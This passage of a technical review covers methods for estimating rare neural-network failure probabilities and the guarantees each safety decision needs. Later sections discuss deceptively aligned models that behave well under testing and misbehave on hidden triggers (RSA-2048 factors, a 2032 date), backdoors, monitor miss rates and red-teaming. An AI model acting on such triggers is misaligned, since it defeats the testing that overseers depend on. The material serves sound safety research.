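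Developers can keep every weight at or below 2 by drawing half of the inputs from D and half from the search, because the combined distribution then gives every input at least half its probability under D. But the resulting upper limit on the failure probability is 6/n, twice the limit from plain sampling. Although the search helps developers find failures, it does not help them rule failures out without further knowledge of the network.

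### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu repeated Wu and Hilton's tests without calibrating the estimates and found that both importance sampling methods often return exactly 0 for the rarest targets, because the search never finds an input that triggers them. Their own method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting, avoids the search over texts by working with the final activations. It has the following steps:

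1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs, record the final activations, and rescale them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
2. Model each rescaled coordinate as an independent Student-t variable, which is like a normal variable but takes extreme values more often.
3. Start with 2,000 of the recorded activations and score each by how far the target's logit is above or below the highest other logit.
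4. Set a threshold that the top 40% of scores pass, discard the rest, and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
5. Move each copy 900 random steps, with a drift towards activations that the fitted distribution makes more probable, and reject any step that would take it below the threshold.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the threshold reaches 0, where the target becomes the top choice, and multiply the surviving shares.

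The estimator writes a tiny probability as a product of moderate ones, as in the method for convex volumes. Estimating a probability of 10^−9 takes 23 levels, and if the copies at each level were independent, the standard deviation of the estimate would be about 13% of the true value.

The next table shows average losses on the four-layer model. The first column repeats Wu and Hilton's calibrated results, and the others come from Parulekar and Liu, who scored the raw estimates with their Shifted-Power Bregman loss. Losses are comparable only within a column.

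| Estimator | Calibrated, Itakura–Saito | Raw, α = 1.5 | Raw, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 1.92 | 707 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 1.48 | 380 | 279,000 |
| QLD | 2.16 | 47 | 857 |
| Activation splitting | not tested | 28 | 4,550 |

A different method does best in each column. The two importance sampling methods come last without calibration, which hides their zero estimates. Splitting has the lowest loss at the symmetric setting, α = 1.5. QLD has the lowest loss at α = 2 because it systematically overestimates, especially for the rarest targets. Parulekar and Liu fixed a bug in the published QLD code, so the first column slightly understates QLD's performance. An estimator chosen from one column could be the worst one for another purpose.

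Splitting gives nearly the same estimate each time it is run on the same target. Parulekar and Liu ran it five times on each of 264 targets, and the typical spread between runs was at most about 0.1 in the base-10 logarithm of the estimate, a factor of about 1.3. The errors varied far more between targets, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 in the logarithm, a factor of 5 to about 1,300. As with the missed trigger, developers who judged accuracy by repeating the procedure would be far too confident.

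Most of the large errors seem to come from the fitted distribution. Parulekar and Liu varied how heavy its tails were and counted the targets whose estimated probability was at least a thousand times too low. On the two-layer model with hexadecimal inputs, this happened for none of the twelve targets with the heaviest tails they tried, one at their standard setting, six with lighter tails and eleven with a normal distribution. The choice hardly mattered for two other input distributions. The estimate can therefore depend on how often activations are far more extreme than any of the 65,536 recorded, and ordinary runs give little information about this.

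Splitting also takes a lot of compute. On the two-layer model it takes about seven minutes per target, compared with one or two minutes for the importance sampling methods and just over a second for QLD. Judging by the operation counts that Parulekar and Liu report, one estimate takes about as much arithmetic as eight million ordinary runs of the model. Estimating all 256 targets for one input distribution with splitting would take roughly half the arithmetic of the brute-force measurement, which gives the probabilities of all tokens at once.

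If the random steps mix well, splitting is an unbiased estimator of the failure probability under the fitted distribution of activations. It is not unbiased for p, because the fit is imperfect and splitting may reach activations that no text produces. Even the lower bound from Markov's inequality therefore does not apply to p. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

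### Rare outputs for a fixed prompt

The tests so far use single tokens and models that always pick the most probable token. Several studies from 2026 instead fix the prompt and estimate how often a model that samples its tokens produces a particular kind of output. The randomness then comes from the sampling, and the second distribution Q is a modified version of the model.

The weight of an output is now a product of ratios, one per token. Each ratio is the token's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one, so small differences compound over a long output. If the two probabilities differ by 5% in the same direction on each of 200 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of about 17,000, and a few outputs can then dominate the estimate.

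*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) builds the modified model by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations, here one that makes harmful answers more likely. To keep the importance weights stable, the method can generate only the first few tokens with the steered model and the rest with the original one, which makes the probability ratio for each later token exactly 1. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) report in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling for harmful outputs with probabilities around 10^−4.

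Yang and colleagues train the modified model by gradient descent, starting from the original model's weights. They optimize a smooth score that pushes the model towards the rare event, so they need no examples of the event. A penalty keeps the modified model's token probabilities close to the original ones. They adjust the penalty's strength during training according to the effective sample size, which measures how evenly the importance weights are spread over the samples.

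The tests covered more than 300 events with independently measured probabilities, some as low as 10^−9, in GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a Gemma-2 model (2.6 billion). For one group of events with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−7, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the compute used for training. On GPT-2 Small, estimates of events below 10^−7 used only 128 samples each. In 95% of repeated runs, their error was below 1.2 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 16.

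Yang and colleagues chose this measure because a finite number of test runs can miss the rare, very large errors that dominate an average squared error. They call the method's main danger under-coverage, which occurs when the modified model seldom produces some of the ways in which the event can happen. The estimate is then usually too low and occasionally far too high, as in the trigger example. The effective sample size does not detect this problem because it depends only on outputs that the modified model has already produced. Because the estimate is unbiased, developers can use Markov's inequality to get a lower bound on the true probability. The error figures for the tested events do not guarantee the same accuracy on others.

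Two other methods don't use a modified model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a random walk over whole outputs, with a score that steers the walk towards the event. Yang and colleagues compared it with their own method and found that it never reached events with probabilities below about 10^−5. They suggest that the walk has trouble reaching isolated groups of failures because it changes outputs only locally.

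Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply splitting to partial outputs in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They generate many outputs with the original model, pause at intervals, and shift sampling towards the partial outputs that look most likely to end in the event. In general, replacing one partial output with two copies that each carry half its weight leaves the average estimate unchanged, so this kind of splitting can improve efficiency without introducing bias.

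It is hard to tell which beginnings are promising. Yang and colleagues point out that the ideal signal would be the probability that the output will end in the event, given its beginning. Before the first token, this probability is p itself, so computing the signal exactly would already solve the problem. Liu and colleagues instead read a signal from the model's internal activations, and report better efficiency and reliability than plain sampling on safety-related tasks with small and large models. If a failure can't be detected in the activations until the last token, splitting earlier does not help, as with the networks discussed earlier that have no useful stages.

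### Extrapolating from more common events

Some methods measure failures that are common enough to observe and project the trend to rarer ones. Prompts differ widely in their elicitation probability, the chance that a prompt produces a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this variation in a test set to forecast the highest elicitation probability among a much larger number n of future prompts.

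For each test prompt with elicitation probability q, Jones and colleagues compute the score −ln(−ln q), which increases with q. Extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in random samples, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls nearly linearly with the score among the highest scores. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. For example, suppose the prompt at the top 1% has q = 10^−6 and the one at the top 0.1% has q = 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and on a straight line it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. At the top 0.001%, or one prompt in 100,000, q is then about 10^−1.8, or 1.7%.

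"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" reports tests on two Claude models and their base models, using automatically generated requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. The tests mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer or keyword, so that the true values were easy to compute. The method used at most 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, and its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

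However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this figure covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

The theory describes the limit of very large samples and does not specify how many prompts are enough. Jones and colleagues note that the fit is sensitive to the choice of test set, which may be too small to show how the extremes really behave. For example, one prompt in 10,000 might contain a jailbreak that nearly always works. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including no such prompt, in which case the jailbreak would not affect the fitted line. The forecasts therefore have no guarantee on additive or relative error for any particular model.

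In the 2026 forum post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri extrapolate between two models instead of between prompts. (A rollout is one sampled output.) They use Qwen 3 4B and a version of it from which somebody has removed the internal direction that produces refusals. For a mixing weight a between 0 and 1, they sample each token from the logits

a × (original logits) + (1 − a) × (modified logits).

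At a = 1 this is the original model, which rarely complies with harmful requests, and at a = 0 it is the modified model, which often does. Pernice and Aranguri found that the logarithm of the compliance rate is roughly linear in a when the rate is below about 50%. Their method starts at a = 0.95 and lowers a in steps of 0.05, trying 10 rollouts at each value, until at least half of them comply. It then works back towards 1 with up to 100 rollouts per step until none comply. Finally, it fits a line to the logarithms of the rates and extends it to a = 1.

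Suppose the rate is 10% at a = 0.5 and 1% at a = 0.7. On a log scale, the line through these two points gives 10^−3.5, or about 0.03%, at a = 1. But if the true rate at a = 0.7 is 1%, 100 rollouts have an 8% chance of producing three or more compliant answers. Three would raise the extrapolated rate to about 0.5%, roughly 16 times as high. Fitting the line to more points reduces this noise.

Pernice and Aranguri tested their method on standard harmful prompts that the original model never complied with in 100 rollouts. They measured how well each method could distinguish the prompts that the model complied with at least once in 100,000 rollouts from the rest. Extrapolation did as well as plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer rollouts, and better than importance sampling with the modified model as Q.

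This test measures how well a method ranks prompts, not its relative error. The score is the chance that the method gives a higher estimate to a prompt from the first group than to one from the second. Estimates that were all a thousand times too low would get the same score. The grouping is also imperfect, since a prompt with a compliance rate of 10^−5 has a 37% chance of ending up in the "never" group.

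Pernice and Aranguri state that the straight line is an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere, and that the method requires a second model in which the failure is common. The line could also miss a second cause of failure. If the original model complied once in 10,000 times for a reason unrelated to refusals, the true rate would level off there while the fitted line kept falling. The extrapolated estimate is biased, so it provides neither an upper nor a lower bound on p.

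### Random networks without sampling

ARC has an estimator that never runs the network on any input, but the theorem about it covers only untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* considers feed-forward networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The estimator tracks the means and covariances of the activations layer by layer, and optionally higher-order quantities that measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution.

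The estimator tracks quantities called cumulants, which are easy to update when a layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix. It must approximate each activation function, which it does with a sum of polynomials. Tracking higher-order cumulants takes more computation but gives a more accurate result in wide networks.

ARC compared its estimator with plain sampling on networks with 256 units per layer, using about 17 billion runs to measure the true averages. It gave both methods the same number of arithmetic operations, because some minor steps take up most of the running time in its current code. With two hidden layers, the better versions of the estimator had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than that of sampling, so their typical error was about 32 times smaller. With four hidden layers, the mean squared error was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the estimator did worse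 than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order.

To test estimation of rare events, ARC replaced the last activation function with a threshold, so that the network's average output became the probability that a value exceeds 3. The estimator used about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary runs of the network. For probabilities of about 1.8×10^−6, a hundred times below 1/5,695, its error was less than 30% of the true value. Plain sampling with 5,695 runs would have a typical error of ten times the true value, which is worse than always answering 0. Sampling would need about 6.3 million runs to match the estimator. The estimator beat sampling and the other methods ARC tried down to probabilities almost 10,000 times below 1/5,695.

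ARC's theorem gives an additive error guarantee that holds on average over random weights, not for every network. For a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, the estimator reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε², where n is the width of the network. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so the estimator is faster by a factor of about n once the network is wide enough and ε is small enough. The small relative errors for rare events are an experimental result.

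None of this contradicts the hardness of relative-error estimation, because random weights are extremely unlikely to produce networks that encode difficult logical formulas. Trained weights, however, are not random. ARC used its estimator to train a small network to imitate a random one. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees weaken once training changes the weights. ARC suggests splitting trained weights into a structured part and a random part and treating the two differently, but leaves the method for future work.

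## Which guarantee each safety decision needs

How much error developers can accept in an estimate of p depends on the decision they are making. Releasing a model, comparing two models and defending against attackers require different guarantees, and only some of these decisions need a small relative error.

### Approving a release

A developer who expects Q queries and accepts an average of F failures needs p to be at most F/Q. If the service with a billion queries a day is allowed an average of one failure per 100 days, then Q is 10^11 and p must be at most 10^−11. The network in the running example, with p = 10^−8, would fail about a thousand times in that period.

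To decide whether p is below a limit, a developer needs an estimate whose additive error is somewhat smaller than that limit. The relative error can be of any size, because the decision is the same whether p is 10^−12 or 10^−30. If the additive error is at most a quarter of the limit, the developer can approve every network whose estimate is at most three quarters of the limit. At the confidence level of the estimate, this rejects every network whose p is above the limit and approves every network whose p is below half the limit.

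An upper bound from failure-free tests takes the least compute of any way to get this guarantee. By the 3/n rule, a limit of 10^−11 takes 3×10^11 runs without a failure, which is 300 days of the service's traffic. At any scale, the developer must run about 3T days' worth of queries to show with 95% confidence that failures occur at most once in T days on average.

An average of one failure in 100 days still means a 63% chance of at least one in that period. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, the developer might want that chance to be below 5%. This lowers the limit on p to about 5×10^−13 and raises the number of clean runs needed to 5.8×10^12, or 16 years of traffic.

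Adding a monitor that blocks harmful outputs doesn't reduce the number of test runs needed if the monitor has to be tested on the network's spontaneous failures. If the monitor misses one harmful output in a thousand, the network's own limit rises from 10^−11 to 10^−8, which takes only 3×10^8 clean runs to show. But the developer must also show that the monitor's miss rate is at most 10^−3, and that takes about 3,000 harmful outputs, all of them caught. A network with p = 10^−8 produces 3,000 harmful outputs in about 3×10^11 runs, which is as many as testing the combined system would take. Developers can instead provoke harmful outputs with jailbreaks, but then they have to assume that the monitor catches the same share of provoked failures as of spontaneous ones.

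### The debate over ultra-high reliability

Aircraft engineers faced the same problem decades earlier. Aviation authorities expect the probability of a catastrophic failure in a flight-critical system to be about 10^−9 per flight hour or less. Showing this by testing takes 3×10^9 hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand.

Two 1993 papers argued that testing cannot support such claims for software. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli, also rejected a popular workaround, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. If two versions each failed once in 10^5 hours, independently of each other, both would fail together only once in 10^10 hours. Butler and Finelli's objection, which also applies to the monitor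 calculation, was that nobody can check the independence at such low rates, because observing joint failures takes as much testing as measuring the whole system.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what an assessor should believe after a long test without a failure. Suppose the assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate λ and gives every value equal weight. After t hours without a failure, the weight on λ is proportional to exp(−λt). The chance of surviving another s hours is the average of exp(−λs) under these weights, which is

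t/(t + s).

After t hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of running another t hours without one. For a 95% chance of running 100 more days without a failure, the assessor needs 1,900 failure-free days of traffic.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that a short test can justify a strong claim only if the assessor already had strong reasons to believe it. A short calculation shows how strong. Suppose an assessor believes with probability θ that the network never fails, and has no particular view about p otherwise. After n clean runs, the chance that the next run fails is at most

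(1 − θ)/θ × 1/(e × n),

because p(1 − p)^n is never much larger than 1/(e × n). With θ = 0.9 and a million clean runs, this is 4×10^−8, compared with 10^−6 for an assessor who starts with equal weight on every p. To get down to 10^−11 with a million runs, θ has to be about 99.997%. For a neural network, the assessor would need something close to a proof that no failing input exists, and short proofs of this kind probably do not exist for every network.

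Unlike aircraft engineers, developers of AI systems can run most of their tests in parallel, so money is a bigger obstacle than time. At a tenth of a cent per query, 3×10^11 test queries would cost $300 million. The test inputs must also follow the distribution of real use, which nobody knows before a new product is released.

Recent AI rules contain no numerical limit like the one in aviation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, such as death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" without giving a probability. Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), developers are expected to estimate the probability of harm, but the estimates can be qualitative. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, usually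 give failure rates on fixed sets of test prompts. Zero failures on 3,000 prompts cannot establish a failure rate below about 10^−3.

### Passing or failing at a threshold

Suppose a regulator sets a threshold of 10^−6, and networks with p above it must fail the test. An upper bound protects the public, but developers of good networks also want to be sure their networks will pass. The earlier test, which requires three million clean runs, rejects a network with p = 10^−7 about a quarter of the time.

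A floor guarantee protects both sides. With a floor of 10^−6 and a factor of 1.5, the regulator rejects a network when the estimate is above 1.5×10^−6. Networks with p up to 10^−6 then pass and networks with p above 2.25×10^−6 fail, each with at least 95% confidence. Networks between those values can pass or fail. This test takes 5.9×10^7 runs. If the regulator wants every network above 10^−6 to fail, it can divide the floor and the cutoff by 2.25, which increases the number of runs to 1.3×10^8.

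The regulator can narrow this grey zone but never remove it. Shrinking it from a factor of 2.25 to 1% takes 5.9×10^11 runs, ten thousand times as many as the wider zone requires. A workable rule therefore needs two thresholds, one below which networks should pass and one above which they should fail.

### Comparing models and measuring improvement

Developers also want to know which of two models fails less often, or whether further training has reduced failures. Upper bounds can't answer these questions. If two models each pass a million tests, each has p below 3×10^−6 with about 95% confidence, but one may still fail a thousand times as often as the other.

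Comparing two models requires the ratio of their failure probabilities, or at least their order. If both estimates are within a factor of c of the truth, they rank the models correctly whenever the true probabilities differ by more than a factor of c². With plain sampling, distinguishing a probability of 10^−8 from one half as large takes about 2.4×10^9 runs per model. The models then fail about 24 and 12 times on average, and the worse model still fails no more often than the better one in about 3% of comparisons.

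Ranking models still works if every estimate is off by the same factor, but a release decision can go wrong, because estimates that are all far too low would make a dangerous network look safe. Overestimates err on the safe side, so Parulekar and Liu suggest that they may be preferable for conservative audits of catastrophic risk. But Quadratic Logit Decomposition overestimates the probabilities of the rarest events most, so using it to compare a model before and after a patch would tend to understate the improvement.

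Even a correct ranking is NP-hard to guarantee for all networks. The network built from a formula on n variables has failure probability p = 0 if the formula has no solution and p ≥ 2^−n otherwise. A network that fails on exactly one pattern of n + 20 fair bits has p = 2^−(n+20). The formula network has the larger p exactly when the formula has a solution, and then by a factor of at least a million. A fast method that ranked two networks correctly whenever their failure probabilities differed by at least that factor would therefore decide satisfiability.

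### When the inputs change

All of these estimates concern a fixed input distribution D. Suppose real inputs come from another distribution D′ that makes no input more than K times as likely as D does. Each failing input then contributes at most K times as much as before, so the new failure probability p′ satisfies

p′ ≤ K × p.

The bound is exact when the shift makes every failing input K times as likely.

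The additive error grows by the same factor. If developers know only that p is at most 10^−6, for K = 10^4 they know only that p′ is at most 10^−2, which allows ten million failures a day. If they have an estimate of 10^−10 that is within a factor of 1.5, p′ is at most 1.5×10^−6, or 1,500 failures a day. A relative guarantee keeps its factor of 1.5 because the shift multiplies both the estimate and the error. Probabilities too small to matter under D can therefore matter after a shift.

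Seemingly small changes can produce a large K. Suppose an input consists of 100 independent bits, and the chance of a 1 rises from 50% to 55% for each bit. The string of all ones becomes 1.1^100 times as likely, or about 13,800 times. Few inputs change by nearly that much, and a bound that takes this into account is

p′ ≤ √(p × W),

where W is the average under D of the squared ratio D′(x)/D(x). Here W is 1.01^100, or about 2.7. If p is at most 10^−6, this gives p′ ≤ 1.6×10^−3, compared with 1.4×10^−2 from K. At p = 10^−10 the bound from K is the tighter one, at 1.4×10^−6.

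To keep p′ below 10^−6 for every shift with K = 10^4, developers need p to be at most 10^−10, which takes 3×10^10 clean runs. If they know D′, they can test on it directly with 3×10^6 runs. The extra runs cover shifts that they cannot predict. When D′ contains inputs that D never produces, K is infinite and testing on D gives no guarantee about p′.

### When somebody searches for failures

An attacker chooses inputs that make the network fail. Anyone who knows the 27-bit pattern from the earlier example can do this, but activating the signature backdoor requires the secret key. To predict what an attacker will achieve, developers need to know whether a trigger exists and how hard it is to find, and they can't learn either from p on a fixed distribution.

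Part of the problem can still be stated as a probability. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* treats a red team, a group that tries to provoke failures before release, as a random process that produces inputs. Let s be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If 10,000 attempts all fail, s is at most 3×10^−4 with 95% confidence. But if users make ten million similar attempts after release, up to 3,000 of those attempts could succeed. Keeping the chance of even one success below 5% requires s to be at most about 5×10^−9, and showing this at the same confidence would take 5.8×10^8 attempts that all fail.

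This treatment works only if attackers search roughly as the red team does. Attackers may have better methods, and once one of them publishes a working prompt, everyone can use it. Guaranteeing that no trigger exists amounts to showing that a formula has no solution, and there is no known efficient general method for doing that.

### The case for low probability estimation

The estimators discussed so far have mostly been tested on ordinary rare outputs, but ARC wants to use them for outputs that would cause large-scale harm. Its example is an AI engineering assistant that must never propose such an output. A program called a catastrophe detector can recognise harmful proposals but takes too much compute to run on everything the assistant produces after training.

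The usual defence is adversarial training, in which a red team searches for failing inputs and developers train the model until it no longer fails on them. ARC lists several ways failures can survive this. Users may try inputs the red team never considered, or search with more resources than the red team had. The model may also avoid harmful behaviour when it detects signs of training.

ARC proposes estimating how likely the red team's process is to find a failure, even if it has never found one. Developers would adjust the input distribution to raise the estimated probability of catastrophe while training the model to lower it, without needing a concrete failing input.

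The main target is a deceptively aligned model, one that behaves well during training so that it can cause harm later. Such a model has to detect whether it is being tested, and it will occasionally make a mistake. If it mistakes a test for real use once in 10^12 test inputs, a red team making a billion attempts has only a 0.1% chance of seeing the harmful behaviour. ARC argues that a benign model would take the same action far less often, because catastrophic actions are too complex to occur by accident.

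If ARC is right about this gap, an estimator used to detect deception only needs to rank models correctly when their probabilities of triggering the detector are very far apart, so its relative error can be large. Suppose a benign model would trigger the detector only when 20 independent features of its output were all extreme, and each had a 1% chance of being extreme. The probability of triggering it would be 10^−40. An estimator that was wrong by a factor of 10^10 in either direction could still distinguish this from 10^−12.

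The detector can spoil this comparison. If harmless outputs trigger it once in a billion inputs, both models have an estimated failure probability of about 10^−9, and the deceptive model's extra 10^−12 barely changes its estimate. ARC acknowledges this problem, and also that a deceptive model could pass as benign if it knew of harmful actions that the detector could not recognise.

Ranking is also NP-hard in the worst case, even when the gap is very large, as the formula comparison shows. ARC accepts that accurate estimation is infeasible in general and aims instead for estimates that use all the information available to the model or to its training process. Its example is a model that acts catastrophically when its input satisfies a particular 3-SAT formula.

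Suppose the formula has 100 variables and 600 clauses. A random clause holds for 7/8 of all settings, so a natural estimate of p is (7/8)^600, or 1.6×10^−35, which is exactly the average of p over random formulas. Nearly all of these formulas have no solution, so p is zero and the estimate has unbounded relative error. This does no harm because the model never fails. If training had selected a formula with a planted solution, however, p would be at least 2^−100, about 50,000 times the estimate. ARC argues that the training process contained the information about the solution, so an estimator updated alongside training could use it too.

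The Alignment Research Center gives another reason to observe training. Most cryptographers, it says, believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing beyond what its inputs and outputs show. An auditor given a network scrambled this way could run only black-box tests, which need at least about 1/p queries.

### Objections and replies

The most detailed criticism is *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), a series of posts by David Matolcsi, who worked as a researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left sceptical of its plans. ARC recommends the posts to readers who want to understand the objections.

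One objection is that the probability of catastrophic behavior on real inputs can depend on correlations in what people write, which studying the network cannot settle. Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and a sample of 10,000 prompts in which each property appears only twice. If the properties are independent, a prompt has all three with probability (2×10^−4)³, or 8×10^−12. If they always appear together, the probability is 2×10^−4, which is 25 million times higher.

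According to Matolcsi, ARC's reply is that an estimator only needs the information contained in the model. If the weights encode a correlation between unkindness and untruthfulness, the estimator should use it, and otherwise the estimator doesn't need to account for it. He considers this reasonable but thinks it means giving up on forecasting ordinary misbehaviour, since a model usually contains no information about how often users will trigger it. Such an estimate would not be enough to approve a release, because the developer needs the failure probability on real traffic.

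The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) more recent overview instead allows estimators to learn the input distribution from samples, as long as they analyse the network itself without samples. Its reasoning is that training has optimised the network to look good and may have optimised it to deceive, whereas nothing has optimised the data in this way. This is plausible for ordinary users but not for attackers, who choose their inputs to cause failures. The overview's worked example also assumes normally distributed inputs with only the mean unknown. Without such an assumption, 10,000 prompts contain very little information about a coincidence that happens once in a billion. The overview says that ARC has spent very little time on these problems.

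Another objection concerns triggers that test distributions almost never produce. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody has found. A deceptive model could behave well until it read the two factors, which it could check by multiplying them, and then attempt a takeover. Matolcsi attributes the example to Paul Christiano, ARC's founder. A test distribution that guesses primes of the right length at random would produce a factor with probability about 10^−305. Even a perfect estimator would give a probability of about that size, and training against that estimate would have no noticeable effect. Matolcsi writes that ARC acknowledges the problem and, as far as he knows, has no solution.

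Hilton has since suggested a possible way around it. Developers might describe a distribution that they cannot sample from, such as "inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros", and use the estimator to predict what the model would do on such inputs. For RSA-2048, the description would be "inputs that contain the correct factors". The estimator would then have to estimate the probability of harm given an event that nobody can produce, and this kind of conditional probability is NP-hard to estimate even to within a fixed additive error. The method could work when the network's structure makes the trigger visible, but the developers would also have to think of the right condition. ARC concedes that a red team may not know about an input that the model expects to encounter.

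The third dispute is about using the estimate only as a training signal. Developers would try to push the number down, and it need not be the true probability of catastrophe. Matolcsi thinks this could be useful, even with much simpler tools than ARC has in mind, but he worries that the input distributions would be hard to construct. They have to consist of realistic inputs and give some weight to failures that developers cannot produce a single example of.

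In Hilton's example of how this might work, a model waits until 2032 to misbehave, and looks for the date in the news articles it receives. Developers cannot write a convincing article from 2032, but they can randomise the details they are unsure of, such as the president's name. Suppose the model checks three such details, and each random choice has a one in a thousand chance of being right. Plain sampling would need about a billion articles to trigger the behaviour, while an estimator that found the three checks inside the network could multiply their probabilities to get 10^−9. Hilton hopes developers could then train the behaviour away without writing a convincing article.

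Matolcsi also worries that training against an imperfect estimate would teach the model to lower the estimate without lowering the actual risk. Developers would find this hard to notice, because if training reduced the estimate from 10^−9 to 10^−10, confirming the improvement by sampling would take billions of runs, which the estimator is meant to avoid. A training signal therefore needs to rank successive versions of a network correctly, including versions that training has pushed towards networks where the estimator is inaccurate.

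Matolcsi worries most that the method may not work at all. As an example, he asks for the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random English words, writes at least a hundred words and ends with "I want to kill you". The model could reach this ending by so many unlikely routes that he does not see how anyone could add up their probabilities. If the model can search the web, the estimate also depends on what it finds there. ARC's later success with random networks does not address his example, because a trained language model has far more structure.

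He also questions what it means for an estimator to know as much as the model. If it means matching a deceptive model's own estimate of how likely its trigger is, developers would have to extract a belief that the model is hiding. That is a different problem, and he thinks calculating probabilities over a whole distribution does not help with it. The other possible meaning is that the estimator must match what the training process "knows", which he could not explain after a year at ARC.

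Both sides consider success unlikely. Matolcsi reports that ARC's researchers usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of working, much higher than his own estimate. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who has come back as executive director, puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI at about 10%. He argues that the work is still worthwhile because a mechanistic explanation of a model's good behaviour in training would help predict when that behaviour will fail, for example if the model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. He thinks the riskiest assumption is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than producing it by training, and he gives this less than an even chance of being true. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

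### Costs by decision

The table uses this section's numbers, at 95% confidence unless stated otherwise. "Blocked" means that no fast method can provide the guarantee for every network, assuming P ≠ NP. Where the answer is "no", sampling works with the stated amount of computation, but cryptographic networks such as the one with a short pseudorandom seed suggest that no method that works for all networks is much faster.

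| Decision | Guarantee needed | Cost by sampling | Blocked by worst-case hardness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release a model that may fail once in 100 days at a billion queries a day | Upper bound of 10^−11 | 3×10^11 clean runs | No |
| Pass or fail a model at a threshold of 10^−6 | Floor guarantee within a factor of 1.5 | 5.9×10^7 runs | No |
| Check whether training has halved a failure rate of 10^−8 | Correct ranking | 2.4×10^9 runs per model, wrong about 3% of the time | Yes, if p can be arbitrarily small |
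| Keep failures below 10^−6 under any shift with K = 10^4 | Upper bound of 10^−10 on the original inputs | 3×10^10 clean runs | No |
| Show that attackers cannot trigger a failure | Proof that no trigger exists, or that nobody can find one | No number of random tests is enough | Yes, for proving that none exists |
| Train against the estimate | Correct ranking of successive versions on a constructed distribution | On the order of 1/p runs per estimate | Yes, unless information from training helps |
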